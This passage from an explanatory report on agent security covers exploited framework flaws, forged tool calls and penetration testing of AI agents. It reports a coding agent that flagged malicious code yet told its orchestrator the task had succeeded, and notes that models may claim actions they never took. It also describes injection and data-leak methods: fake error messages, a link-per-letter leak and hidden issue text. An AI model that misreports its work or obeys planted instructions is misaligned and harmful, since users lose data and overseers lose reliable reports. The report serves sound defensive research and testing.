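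Attackers also still use old flaws. In November 2026, 18 months after CVE-2025-3248 entered the KEV catalog, posts collected by cvemon described an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run by an AI agent. VulnCheck caught an attacker at the same address exploiting the 2025 flaw on a decoy Langflow server to look for keys for AI services. Trent says ransomware gangs have used this flaw too.

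Attacking Langflow no longer takes much skill. Metasploit is a public toolkit of ready-made attacks that Rapid7 maintains, mainly for penetration testers. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that the toolkit's October release added six attacks on Langflow, five of which exploit critical flaws that allow code execution. Testers can use them to prove to a client that a server is vulnerable, but criminals can download them too.

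Attackers have also targeted other software that companies use to run AI. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names LiteLLM, which passes an application's requests to different model providers; Kestra, which automates workflows; and Starlette, a Python library for building web servers. None of these is an agent framework in the sense used here, and many programs unrelated to AI use Starlette.

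All this evidence is biased towards attacks on exposed servers, because decoys and scanners detect attackers who search the internet for them, and Langflow is an easily recognised server. If someone used a planted email to attack a LangChain agent inside a bank, no decoy would record it, and the bank might never discover or disclose it. The records clearly show that criminals attack exposed agent servers within days or even hours, but they provide very little evidence of how often anyone exploits the LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI flaws described earlier.

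### Google's and Microsoft's development tools

Google's ADK had a flaw similar to Langflow's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) describes it as a combination of missing authentication and code injection that let anyone who could reach an ADK server run code on it. The flaw affected ADK from version 1.7.0 until Google fixed it in 1.28.1 and in 2.0.0a2, a preview of the next major version. Developers had to redeploy their production servers with the new version and upgrade any local copy of ADK Web, the browser interface they use to develop agents.

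In April 2026, the security vendor Aikido (2026) reported another vulnerability in ADK Web. Developers can describe an agent in a configuration file, and a malicious file loaded through the web interface could pass arguments to code that executes tools. Google fixed this in version 1.31.1. In September, Google disclosed CVE-2026-79696, which let an attacker without an account run code by having ADK Web replay a crafted recording of a test session. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-79696* (2026), the vulnerability affected versions 2.0.0 through 2.6.0, had a severity score of 10, and arose from an incomplete list of forbidden modules in Python's standard library. LangChain's PALChain and CrewAI's fallback had failed for the same reason.

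The score of 10 reflects the worst case. The September flaw worked only where pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, was installed. A carefully built production server usually doesn't have it, but developers' machines often do. ADK Web is meant for those machines, which often hold source code and cloud credentials that an attacker would want.

Keeping a development server off the internet may not protect it if an agent on the same machine browses the web. Microsoft combined three minor flaws in AutoGen Studio, the visual builder for AutoGen, into a remote code execution attack called AutoJack. Fadilpašić reported that the attack began when an agent visited an untrusted website. The attacker therefore didn't have to connect to the server from outside. A server that accepts every request from its own machine also accepts requests that a malicious page causes an agent or browser there to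 send, so even a local server needs a real login.

### Forged tool calls

A forged tool call is one that no model produced, but it has the same form as a real call and the framework executes it the same way.

Suppose the phone company's agent can issue refunds, and its instructions tell the model to check the purchase first. The framework stores the conversation as a list of messages. If the last message is a tool call, the framework runs the tool as if the model had just requested it. A customer who can add a whole message to the list, not just text within a message, can end the list with a call to the refund tool for any amount. The framework then issues the refund without running the model, so the purchase is never checked.

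In the summer of 2026, Amazon, Google and the web development company Vercel each fixed a flaw of this kind, and the four resulting CVEs became known as CoreBreak. Amazon's flaw was in Bedrock AgentCore, a cloud service that runs agents for customers, and it worked almost exactly like the refund example. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) explains that the service could directly run a tool named in a tool call if that call was in the last message of a request. AWS now rejects tool calls that a caller places in the last message, and customers had nothing to install because AWS runs the service itself. The bulletin credits Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber with reporting the flaw.

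Attackers could forge a person's approval in Google's ADK, which lets developers require confirmation before a risky tool runs. The agent pauses, someone approves the call, and the framework records the answer in the session history and continues. An attacker who could insert events into that history could add an approval for a call that nobody had proposed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), ADK failed to check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, and whether the approved arguments matched the original tool call. Google scored the flaw 9.3. The score's components indicate that a proof of concept existed but that Google knew of no attacks. Aviatrix, a network security vendor, lists versions before 2.5.0 as affected.

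Vercel's two flaws were in components that connect its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. The coding agent works in a sandbox but can request certain tools on the host machine, such as one that looks up a password or publishes a website. A relay decides which requests from the sandbox to accept. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the relay trusted any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. A command line is the text used to start a process, so other programs in the sandbox could easily include that path in theirs. A malicious package that the agent installed during a build could therefore use the host's tools without involving the model.

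The Vercel flaws were a risk only on Linux, when a session was active and the developer had given the agent tools on the host. The flaw in the Codex component had a moderate severity score of 6.3. Vercel fixed it in version 1.0.29 and fixed the flaw in the OpenCode component, which Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64651* (2026) covers, in version 1.0.28. Both fixes came out on July 10, according to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*.

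All three companies had failed to check that the model had actually made the tool call. Vercel's fix for the Codex component adds this check. When the model makes a tool call, the software that observes it creates a short-lived, single-use authorisation for that tool and those exact arguments. The relay accepts a request only if it matches an authorisation. Amazon's fix is simpler because the service refuses all tool calls supplied by callers at the point where they could do harm, so it no longer has to decide which are genuine.

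Many of the safeguards that companies put on agents check the text going into the model or the reply coming out. A forged tool call involves neither, so these safeguards can't detect it.

| Safeguard | Effect on a forged tool call |
|---|---|
| Instructions or training that make the model refuse | None, because the model never sees the request |
| A filter that looks for prompt injection in the model's input | None, because the framework sends nothing to the model |
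| A check on the model's reply | None, because there is no reply |
| Approval by a person | Stops the call, unless the attacker can forge the approval or the forged call skips that step |
| A limit inside the tool, such as a maximum refund | Still applies |
| Restricting the agent's tools and permissions | Still limits the damage |

AWS makes the last point in its own defence. An attacker could use only the tools that a customer had configured, so an agent without tools was not at risk. The attacker also had to be an authenticated user, who could often have asked the agent in plain language to use the same tools, and the agent might well have agreed. The forged call matters when the model would have refused or chosen safer arguments, as with the refund.

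Who counts as an authenticated user depends on the application. If the phone company's website forwards everything a customer types as plain text, the customer can't create a tool call, because the service will treat even an exact copy of one as ordinary text. The risk is much greater if the website accepts whole messages from the customer's browser and forwards them unchanged. Developers sometimes do this because it is an easy way to keep a conversation going without storing it on the server.

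Even a perfect check of where a tool call came from can't show whether the call is a good idea. If an injected instruction persuades the model to issue a refund, the call does come from the model, so Vercel's one-time authorisation would let it through. The check stops forged calls from bypassing the safeguards around the model, but those safeguards are still limited. A maximum refund built into the tool would help against both forged calls and injected instructions.

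## How tools, plugins and other agents widen the attack surface

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input or extract data. In an agent, these points matter mostly in combination, because an attacker uses something the agent reads to trigger something it can do. An agent that reads strangers' email but has no tools can at worst mislead its owner, and an agent with a refund tool is fairly safe if only company staff can write what it reads. An agent that reads strangers' email and can also issue refunds might pay whoever sent the email.

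Suppose the phone company's support agent reads three kinds of text that outsiders can write: customers' messages, old support tickets and web pages. It also has four tools that could do damage, for issuing refunds, sending email, changing delivery addresses and running code. Any of the inputs could carry an instruction to misuse any of the tools, so a tester has 3 × 4 = 12 paths to check. If the company then lets the agent open email attachments and cancel contracts, there are 4 × 5 = 20 paths. These additions create eight more paths because the new input can reach every tool and every old input can reach the new tool.

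A tester can't rule out many of these paths by monitoring the network perimeter. The model chooses which tools to call, and in what order, at runtime, and Google warns developers who use ADK that traditional perimeter security doesn't show what happens inside.

### Where the count misleads

The count gives every tool equal weight. A code interpreter that can do anything its sandbox allows adds one to the count, and so does a refund tool with a twenty-dollar limit. A developer could also lower the count by merging two tools into one, without making the agent any safer.

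That count is too low when tools feed each other. With three inputs and four tools, there are 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 paths that pass through two different tools. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu and Nan, 2026) studies flaws that appear only in such sequences, where one tool stores data and another later uses it as input. For example, one tool might save a customer's attachment to disk, which is harmless by itself, and another might run scripts from the same folder. Testing each tool alone would miss the problem. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a related threat, in which one of an agent's tools harvests or corrupts another's data. A plugin can therefore be dangerous to install even if it has no dangerous powers of its own.

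The count can also be too high, since ordinary code may block some paths. If the address tool accepts only addresses already on the customer's account, a malicious web page can't use it to divert a phone to a stranger. The count also leaves out attacks that bypass the model, such as forged tool calls and requests to an exposed server. It shows how fast the testing work grows and which pairs nobody has examined, but it is a poor way to compare the safety of two agents.

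### Whose authority the agent uses

These paths are dangerous because an agent, like a single web-fetching tool, can be a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, trace the idea to work by Hardy in 1988. Ordinary access checks don't catch the problem. When the support agent requests a record from the order database, the database confirms that the agent may read it, but it can't check whether the request originated with the customer concerned, a different customer or a sentence on a web page.

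As Constantin reported in July 2026, the security firm Manifold found that any extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that a person had clicked. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, or critical if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking. The attacker didn't need to deceive the model, because the task was legitimate even though the user hadn't requested it.

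### The lethal trifecta

Some combinations of tools are much more dangerous than others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against combining three things in one agent: private data that it can read, text that strangers may have written, and some means of sending information out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in that text that makes the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three is missing, because the attacker then has no private data to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to get the data out.

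A single tool can give an agent access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and a way to send data out. An email tool reads private messages, receives messages from anyone who knows the address and sends replies. GitHub's official server for MCP, the interface through which agents connect to outside tools, could read issues filed by strangers, read private code and publish proposed changes. When researchers reported that this combination allowed data theft from finished products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which data could leave. Willison worries that because MCP users mix tools from many sources, no vendor can see the dangerous combination, let alone fix it.

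The channels through which an agent can leak data can also be hard to recognise. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent, could connect only to approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own service. Researchers at Prompt Armor planted instructions that made the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account on that service. In July 2026, Willison described a subtler leak in Claude's web-fetching tool. The tool refused to visit addresses that the model had made up, but it followed links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, so that the agent spelled out the user's name through the links it chose. The site also extracted the user's home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

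An attacker can also do harm without stealing data. A stranger who talks the phone company's agent into an undeserved refund needs neither private data nor a channel for sending it out. A broader guideline, the Agents Rule of Two, covers this case better. As McKerchar explains it in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security vendor Sophos, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems and change anything outside itself. A useful support agent breaks this rule too, because it has to read customers' messages, look up their orders and act on their requests. McKerchar accepts that useful agents will break the rule, and reports that companies have abandoned trials of agents that were too restricted to be worth having.

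### One agent's output as another's instructions

Developers could try to satisfy such rules by having one agent read strangers' text and another hold the powerful tools. This helps only if the second agent doesn't automatically do what the first one tells it. An agent usually hands over a task without any record of where the content came from, so an instruction from a web page then looks like a request from a trusted part of the same system.

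Triedman and colleagues tested how well attackers could exploit this in the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT frameworks, using two OpenAI and two Google models. In the simplest attack, a user asks the system to show the contents of a file. One agent opens the file, which contains a fake error message saying that the file has to be run before anyone can read it. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, mistakes this for a real status report and tells a third agent to run the file. The code in the file then opens a connection that gives the attacker control of the machine.

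The researchers tried three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's request, with ten trials of each combination. When they put the attack on a web page, the code ran in an average of 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and the method of coordination. Three older types of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of trials on the same systems. Results varied widely between models. The attack succeeded every time against AutoGen with GPT-4o-mini when the agents took turns in a fixed order, but only 2% of the time against MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The reported averages may also be too low. The paper gives 58% to 64% for AutoGen, but its separate figures for each model average 67% to 77%.

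Refusals by individual agents didn't reliably protect the system. In several CrewAI trials, the coding agent identified the program as malicious and put a warning next to it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then instructed the agent to run the code.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) used LangChain and LangGraph to build agents around 18 models and tried to make the agents install malware. They succeeded with 17 models (94.4%) when they gave the instruction directly and with 15 (83.3%) when they hid it in a document the agent retrieved. In a third test, one agent read the poisoned document and asked a second agent, which could run commands, to carry out the instruction. This attack succeeded with all 18 models, including three that had resisted one or both of the others.

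This doesn't mean that the attack always works, because the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if it failed once. A model that resisted nine attempts in ten would still have about an 85% chance of failing at least once in 18 independent attempts. The second agent's only job was to execute whatever the first one sent, and its short system prompt gave little guidance on security. The experiment shows that models accept dangerous orders in that role, but a developer had to create the role and leave it unguarded.

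It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from having several agents. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, proposes removing the connection between the agents and checking whether the attack still works. If it works equally well, a single agent would have had the same weakness. Triedman and colleagues compared their false error messages with older injections, so they changed both the wording of the attack and its target. Later evidence suggests that the wording matters a good deal. *VATS*, which tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two other recent models, found that instructions hidden in a tool's error messages, which prompt a model to correct something no matter who wrote them, succeeded three times as often as standard indirect injections.

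Lupinacci and colleagues come closer to the right comparison because they tested the same models and malicious commands with one agent and with two. But only three models changed from resistant to vulnerable on the poisoned document, and the second agent had a different role as well as a different source of orders. Yang and colleagues also caution that adding agents sometimes reduces risk. For example, one agent could check another's work, provided the checking agent can see where a request came from.

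Much of this research uses old models. *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a study of six cooperating agents that analyse financial documents, appeared in September 2026 but tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. For each attack, it reports the highest success rate among the three. Exact percentages from such studies are a poor guide to how vulnerable an agent built today would be. The lack of any record of where a message came from is a more lasting problem because it is part of the system's design.

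### An agent that called another agent at Google

In August 2026, the security vendor Pillar Security published a case from adk-python, the public GitHub repository where Google develops ADK. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two kinds of agent there. A triage agent read, labelled and commented on changes that outsiders proposed. A more powerful agent, based on Gemini, could act on the repository, but it started only when a project member or another trusted person called it by name in a comment.

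Google had given the triage agent an ordinary user account with the status of a trusted collaborator, so its comments passed the check meant to keep strangers away from the second agent. Lisichkin wrote a proposed change whose description told the triage agent to post a comment calling the second agent, and presented the comment as a normal step in the project's review process. The triage agent posted it. Because the check covered which account posted the comment but not who had decided what it said, the second agent started work on a stranger's instructions.

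Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, although Lisichkin carried out the attack in a copy of the vulnerable production setup. In the copy, the second agent could run commands and expose an access token that let an attacker edit other people's comments and approve changes. The attacker could then make it look as if a maintainer had requested a review of a malicious change and the change had passed.

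A maintainer would still have had to merge the change into ADK, and Google's programme excludes attacks that depend on deceiving a person, so Google paid no reward. It did credit the report and strengthen the repository's defences. According to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), Google deleted the vulnerable workflows.

### Many keys on one machine

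Just after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added two more automated workflows to the repository. One analysed user-reported problems, and the other wrote code to fix them. A filter let the agent run only two programs, but one of them can start other programs, so the filter had the same weakness as those in front of a shell. Lisichkin found that someone could run commands on the agent's host machine just by filing a report. That machine held the triage account's access token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud account key. Outsiders can't see what those keys allowed, so the possible damage is uncertain.

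An agent's host tends to collect keys because each tool needs one. The phone company's agent might have keys for the order database, the payment processor, the email service and the model provider. An attacker who breaks into the host gets access to all four services instead of just one, and can combine them, for example by looking up a customer's order and then sending a convincing message about it from the company's real address. The activity may also look normal, because the host is supposed to use those keys.

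The host is often easier to break into as well, since a flaw in any one connector may be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a host runs ten connectors, each with a 2% chance in a given year of a flaw that lets an attacker take over the process. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Any such flaw exposes all ten keys, so even a flaw in a weather lookup tool can expose the key to the payment system.

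This argument assumes that the keys are in the agent's own process or within its reach, as they are by default in many frameworks. McKerchar distinguishes between keeping keys out of the text sent to the model and keeping them away from the agent's process altogether. The first measure doesn't protect them if an attacker takes over the process. A sandbox doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent that needs both a key and internet access can leak the key from inside the sandbox. But a company can monitor and replace keys more easily when they are gathered in one place than when they are scattered across employees' laptops. The value of such a collection to an attacker depends on how much each key permits.

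### Flaws in 118 MCP servers

Each new tool adds its own code, and many users install MCP servers that strangers wrote. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large test of such code using fuzzing, which means automatically running a program on many unusual inputs to find ones it handles badly. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a tool that reads a forbidden file may return it without any error. The researchers therefore checked each tool's behavior against the description it gives the model. For example, if the description says that an argument is a file in the user's workspace, the tool should refuse a path that leads elsewhere.

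The researchers started with 13,875 entries in a public collection of MCP servers. After removing duplicates, little-used projects and servers written in languages other than Python and JavaScript, they had 1,847 code repositories, of which 1,404 contained at least one tool. They could install 482 of these and get at least one successful call from 273. Fuzzing produced 508 possible bugs. They checked these by hand, rejected 103 and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs affecting 343 tools on 118 servers.

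| Kind of bug | Number | What an attacker may be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | Have the tool return harmful text, which may run as a script if an application displays it as a web page |
| Path traversal | 64 | Reach files outside the intended folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Insert false entries in the tool's logs |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Make the server contact internal addresses |
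| Data exfiltration | 5 | Get the tool to send out data that it should keep private |
| Command injection | 3 | Run operating system commands |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | Find data that the tool should have deleted |

Reflected output and log injection make up 173 of the 253 bugs, or 68%. These usually cause serious damage only when combined with another weakness. The 64 path traversal bugs are more worrying, because reading the right file can be enough to steal a password. Four servers damaged the researchers' test machine during fuzzing. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another started processes without limit.

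The bugs affected 43% of the 273 servers, but this figure can't be applied to MCP servers in general because the researchers could only test those that ran without a login or an outside service. That excluded many servers that connect to company email, payments and databases. The researchers found bugs in 10% of the 3,405 tools the paper lists, but only about 1,500 tools ran in each of the repeated tests, so the rate among tools they could examine was probably more than twice as high.

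A bug in a tool is a vulnerability only if an attacker can control the tool's arguments. Ananto and colleagues argue that developers should assume attackers can, and demonstrate this with an attack they call Repeat-After-Me. The attacker writes a tool call in the format the framework recognises and asks the model to repeat it word for word. The framework then executes the repeated text as a real tool call. The attack worked in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework, ADK 2.0 and Amazon's Strands. Checking that the model produced the call, as Vercel does to block forged tool calls, wouldn't necessarily help, because in this attack the model does produce it.

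### Agents that test security

Penetration testers have begun to use agents that scan a network, choose and run attacks, and decide what to try next. Such an agent has the lethal trifecta almost by definition, because it collects the client's passwords and private files, reads whatever the target's machines send back, and needs a network connection to work. It also has attack tools. Anyone who has already broken into the client's network, or has set up a decoy there, can write text for the agent to read.

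An attacker could plant an instruction for an AI penetration testing agent in the banner that gives a server's name and version. The instruction might tell the agent to skip a vulnerable machine, report that the network is safe, or attack somebody else's system. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, point out that safeguards built for chatbots are a bad fit, because an authorised command can look almost the same as an unauthorised one. A scan of the client's server and a scan of a hospital's server may differ only in a few digits of an address. A model trained to refuse anything that looks like an attack would be useless for this work, but one trained to carry out attacks is less likely to refuse when the target changes.

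Rahul Dev T Y and Nath rated 20 of these systems on six kinds of exposure. They rated 15 "high" for attacks through the text the model reads while working, and 13 "high" for attacks on how the system executes tools. They also rated ten of the 11 multi-agent systems "high" for attacks on communication between agents. They based the ratings on published descriptions of the designs, and nobody checked them by attacking the systems. "High" means that a design is directly exposed and its authors reported no protection, so a system with an undocumented safeguard could have been rated too harshly. PentestGPT, in which a person reviews the agent's commands before they run, got a medium rating for tool execution.

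### Human error and faster repairs

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that the people who would otherwise do the work get tired, misread commands, approve things without looking and leave known flaws unrepaired for months. Good agents could also shorten the time between discovering a flaw and repairing it, which matters when attackers can start within 20 hours, as they did with Langflow. Agents can also test systems that nobody has time to test by hand, although how well they find flaws is a separate question.

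Some evidence for the point about human error comes from Anthropic, which recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. As Willison reported in August 2026, Anthropic says its "auto mode", in which software reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89%. The company also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

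Anthropic sells the product, and paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own systems, but the gap is large enough to be good evidence that asking a person to approve every few steps provides little protection. The prompt injection result is harder to interpret. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts at the same scenario are not fully independent, and if only the 72 scenarios count, the limit rises to about 4%. Willison also doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's test instructions tell the agent to first fetch some files with a second package that steals data, a step that looks just like ordinary development work.

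A lower average error rate is stronger evidence of protection against accidents than against attacks. If an agent deletes the wrong file half as often as a person does, the company is better off. But an attacker who finds a message that works can send it again to every company that uses the same agent.

Using agents to patch software faster raises the same difficulty, because a repair agent has to read bug reports and have permission to change the code. Google's second pair of workflows was meant to speed up repairs this way, and it let a stranger's report reach a machine with three valuable keys. Agents can help with patching more safely when they don't need to read text from the public. An agent that compares installed versions with official advisories and proposes an update could have helped many of the teams still downloading old releases of LangChain. A person can then review one finished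 change, which is more realistic than approving hundreds of separate commands. A maintainer at Google would have had to do this kind of review before the malicious code entered ADK.

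## How a penetration test of an agent system is carried out

The phone company could install the latest release of every framework it uses and still have an agent that pays refunds to strangers. A penetration test looks for such faults in a company's own setup, so testers spend much of their time on details that don't appear in any CVE, such as which database account the agent uses and who can add files to the folder it reads.

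### Permission, scope and attackers

The owner's written permission should set the test's scope and dates and name a contact for the testers to call if something breaks. Agents complicate the scope because they can act on systems that nobody meant to include. If testers plant an instruction in a support ticket and the agent responds by emailing a real customer, the test has gone outside its scope, even though the testers only edited a ticket. The owner also can't authorise an attack on its payment processor or on an MCP server that somebody else runs.

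Testers can avoid many of these problems by working on a separate copy of the agent with invented customers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM Research carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. In one, the team received its own copy of the product in an isolated pre-production environment. Results from a copy are reliable only if its tools and permissions match those of the real system. If the copy has a dummy refund tool with no spending limit, a successful attack on it doesn't show that the real tool would have issued the refund.

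The testers and the owner also decide which attackers to imitate. For the phone company, these might be a visitor without an account, a customer, a supplier whose manuals the agent reads, and an employee. The testers note what each can write, which replies they can see and what they are already allowed to do. An attack counts as a finding only if it lets someone see or do more than they were already allowed to. In the test of an agent-building platform, for example, the IBM team ruled out users who deliberately build a malicious agent, because anyone on such a platform can do that without exploiting a flaw.

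### What the agent can reach, and what the testers can see

*A Technical Framework for Penetration Testing Agentic AI Systems* (Swetambari, 2025), written for the security firm Network Intelligence, starts with an inventory of the model, the framework, every tool, the agent's memory stores, and the accounts and keys the agent uses for other services. The inventory also lists each website, document store and database that the agent reads, and who can write to each.

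The testers need to know what each key permits in practice, which may differ from what the developers intended. A developer might say a payment key is for looking up invoices when the payment processor's settings also let it issue refunds. The testers then use the inventory to list the paths from untrusted text to powerful tools, such as the 12 in the phone company's original agent.

The owner hands over more of this in a white-box test than in a black-box test. In penetration testing, white-box access usually means access to the source code and design documents, whereas Shahriar and colleagues use the term for access to the model's weights. Eykholt and colleagues had the code and an infrastructure diagram for one product, but they planned attacks that assumed the attacker could see only its output. They say that the extra access sped up the work and that a determined attacker could have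 inferred similar information.

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes an exercise in which the security company Quarkslab had much less information. The target was a company's customer support assistant, and Quarkslab never learned which model it used. But the assistant's answers included run identifiers with a prefix that LangChain assigns, which showed that it was built with LangChain.

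A black-box test gives a realistic picture of what a stranger could do in the few weeks a test usually lasts, but a real attacker may have months. White-box access is therefore better for an owner who wants to find as many flaws as possible for a fixed fee.

### Lists of what to test

Two public guides help testers avoid missing a whole category of attack. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists ten risks. The right-hand column below shows how each one applies to the phone company's agent.

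| OWASP entry | What a tester could try |
|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Put an instruction in an old ticket and see whether the agent abandons its task to follow it |
| Tool Misuse | Get the refund tool to pay back more than the customer spent |
| Identity and Privilege Abuse | Use one customer's session to open another customer's order |
| Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Connect a test tool with a misleading description |
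| Unexpected Code Execution | Get a customer's text to run in the code tool |
| Memory and Context Poisoning | Plant a false rule in one session and look for it in the next |
| Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Send the refund agent a message that appears to come from another agent |
| Cascading Failures | Give one agent a false stock report and follow the effects on the others |
| Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | See whether staff approve a bad refund when the agent justifies it well |
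| Rogue Agents | Check whether the agent hides actions or continues after an order to stop |

Reviewers from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon and other organisations checked the list. The announcement states that the risks aren't theoretical, but it cites a real incident for only six of the ten. It cites none for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. A tester would still be right to try all ten, since incidents involving the other four may have gone unreported.

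OWASP's list covers what could go wrong but not how to test for it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that worked with OWASP's AI Exchange, sets out test steps under 12 headings in its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). To test permissions, the tester gives the agent a task that needs temporary administrator rights, tries to use those rights for something unrelated, and then checks whether the agent has lost them at the end. To test the people or programs meant to supervise the agent, the tester suppresses or delays alerts and watches whether the system stops, escalates the problem or carries on.

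Huang (2025), the guide's lead author, warns that some of its methods are not yet established standards. The guide also leaves out conventional application testing because it assumes readers already know how to do it. That is reasonable for experienced testers, but a team that followed only the guide could test whether an agent's goals can be manipulated and miss that its Langflow server signs in every visitor as a superuser. The guide doesn't rank risks by importance either, so testers need their own method for deciding which findings are serious.

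People can first practise attacking agents in a controlled environment with FinBot, an application that OWASP (2025) provides.

### From a planted sentence to a real effect

After listing the paths, testers work through the inputs one at a time. They might start by planting a harmless instruction whose effect is easy to recognise, such as asking the agent to use an unusual word in its next answer. If the word appears, text from that input can influence the model. Next they try to get the model to call a tool and see whether the tool's own checks stop the call. On the phone company's test copy, they would finish by confirming that the payment system had recorded a refund.

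Influence over the model's text is usually a weak finding until the testers combine it with another weakness. Quarkslab's *From Prompt to Pwned* describes an assistant that could be told to end its answer with active web content. The chat page lacked a proper policy limiting which scripts a browser may run, so the content ran, but only in the tester's own browser. The testers then used other misconfigurations in the web application to reach other users and eventually took over an administrator's account. They had to test the model and the website together, because a test of the model alone would have ended with an odd-looking reply, and a test of the website alone might have overlooked the model as a source of scripts.

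Testing for attacks on memory takes more than one session. In Swetambari's procedure, the tester gives the agent a false rule, opens a new session to see whether the agent still applies it, and then repeats the check from a second user's account. The last step shows whether the false rule affects only the customer who planted it or other customers too.

Testers can automate much of this with *PyRIT*, Microsoft's open-source toolkit (version 1.2.1 as of December 2026). It can send prepared prompts in bulk, or have one model attack another over several turns, with the attacking model adapting each message to the last reply. A scoring component, often another model, judges whether the attack worked, and the toolkit records every exchange. Microsoft also runs PyRIT in its cloud platform as a service for testing models and agents (Microsoft, 2025).

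PyRIT works mainly with text, which seriously limits its use for testing agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT could test what a model wrote about using a tool but couldn't observe whether the agent had called the tool. It also couldn't track an agent's internal state or test several agents working together. A scorer that reads only the reply can be wrong, because a model may write that it sent an email when it didn't, or reply with concerns about a dangerous program but run it anyway.

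The Alliance published its evaluation on June 15, 2026. Version 1.0.0 of PyRIT followed on July 24, according to *PyRIT*, an overview by the consultancy Rubinlake, so newer releases may have closed some of the gaps. For example, PyRIT can now operate complete applications through a web browser, although the browser still doesn't show which tools the agent called. The Alliance also found that the toolkit needs an expert to choose the attacks and interpret the results. Finding a model to write the attacks takes effort too, because many models refuse.

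Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) describes RAMPART, a tool that uses PyRIT's attacks and checks which tools the agent called and what changed as a result. Developers connect RAMPART to their own agent through a small adapter, which makes these checks possible. It is meant for those developers, and an outside tester without access to the system's internals would have trouble using it this way.

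### IBM's test of a GitHub assistant

The first product that Eykholt and colleagues tested finds and fixes bugs in code stored on GitHub, where people report problems as "issues". To request help, a developer puts a special tag on an issue. The product then passes the issue's text and comments, with a copy of the code, to one or more agents that look for the cause and suggest a repair. A judging step selects a suggestion, using either a majority vote or a model, and posts it as a comment. If the developer has enabled editing, other agents can write the new code and submit it for the developer to approve.

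The team considered two kinds of attacker. A contributor could read the code and open issues but not change anything, so they had to hide instructions in an issue and wait for an owner to tag it. An owner could also edit the code and apply tags. Either might want to introduce a flaw into somebody else's software, steal confidential data, or take over the machines that ran the assistant.

A contributor could corrupt the assistant's repairs without inside knowledge. The assistant compared the error messages in an issue with the code, but when the two disagreed, it often relied on the issue. A contributor could therefore invent an error and tell the assistant to alter its working copy of the code to match. The original code stayed the same, but the false evidence influenced the repair the assistant recommended.

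Attackers could also refine an injection on a project of their own before trying it on a more valuable one, because the assistant was open to the public and gave detailed feedback even when an injection failed. The owner might not notice anything suspicious when tagging the issue, because GitHub's formatting lets a writer hide text. The assistant read the raw version, including the hidden instructions.

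The second set of findings concerned the machines the assistant ran on. Its agents could run only the shell commands on a list that the developers had compiled mainly from commands the assistant used in benchmark tests. The developers had left out commands they considered dangerous and banned certain options for the rest. But some of the permitted utilities had lesser-known features that could run other programs, a weakness Adversa AI later found in other agents. Both kinds of attacker could use these features to execute code on the host through a malicious issue.

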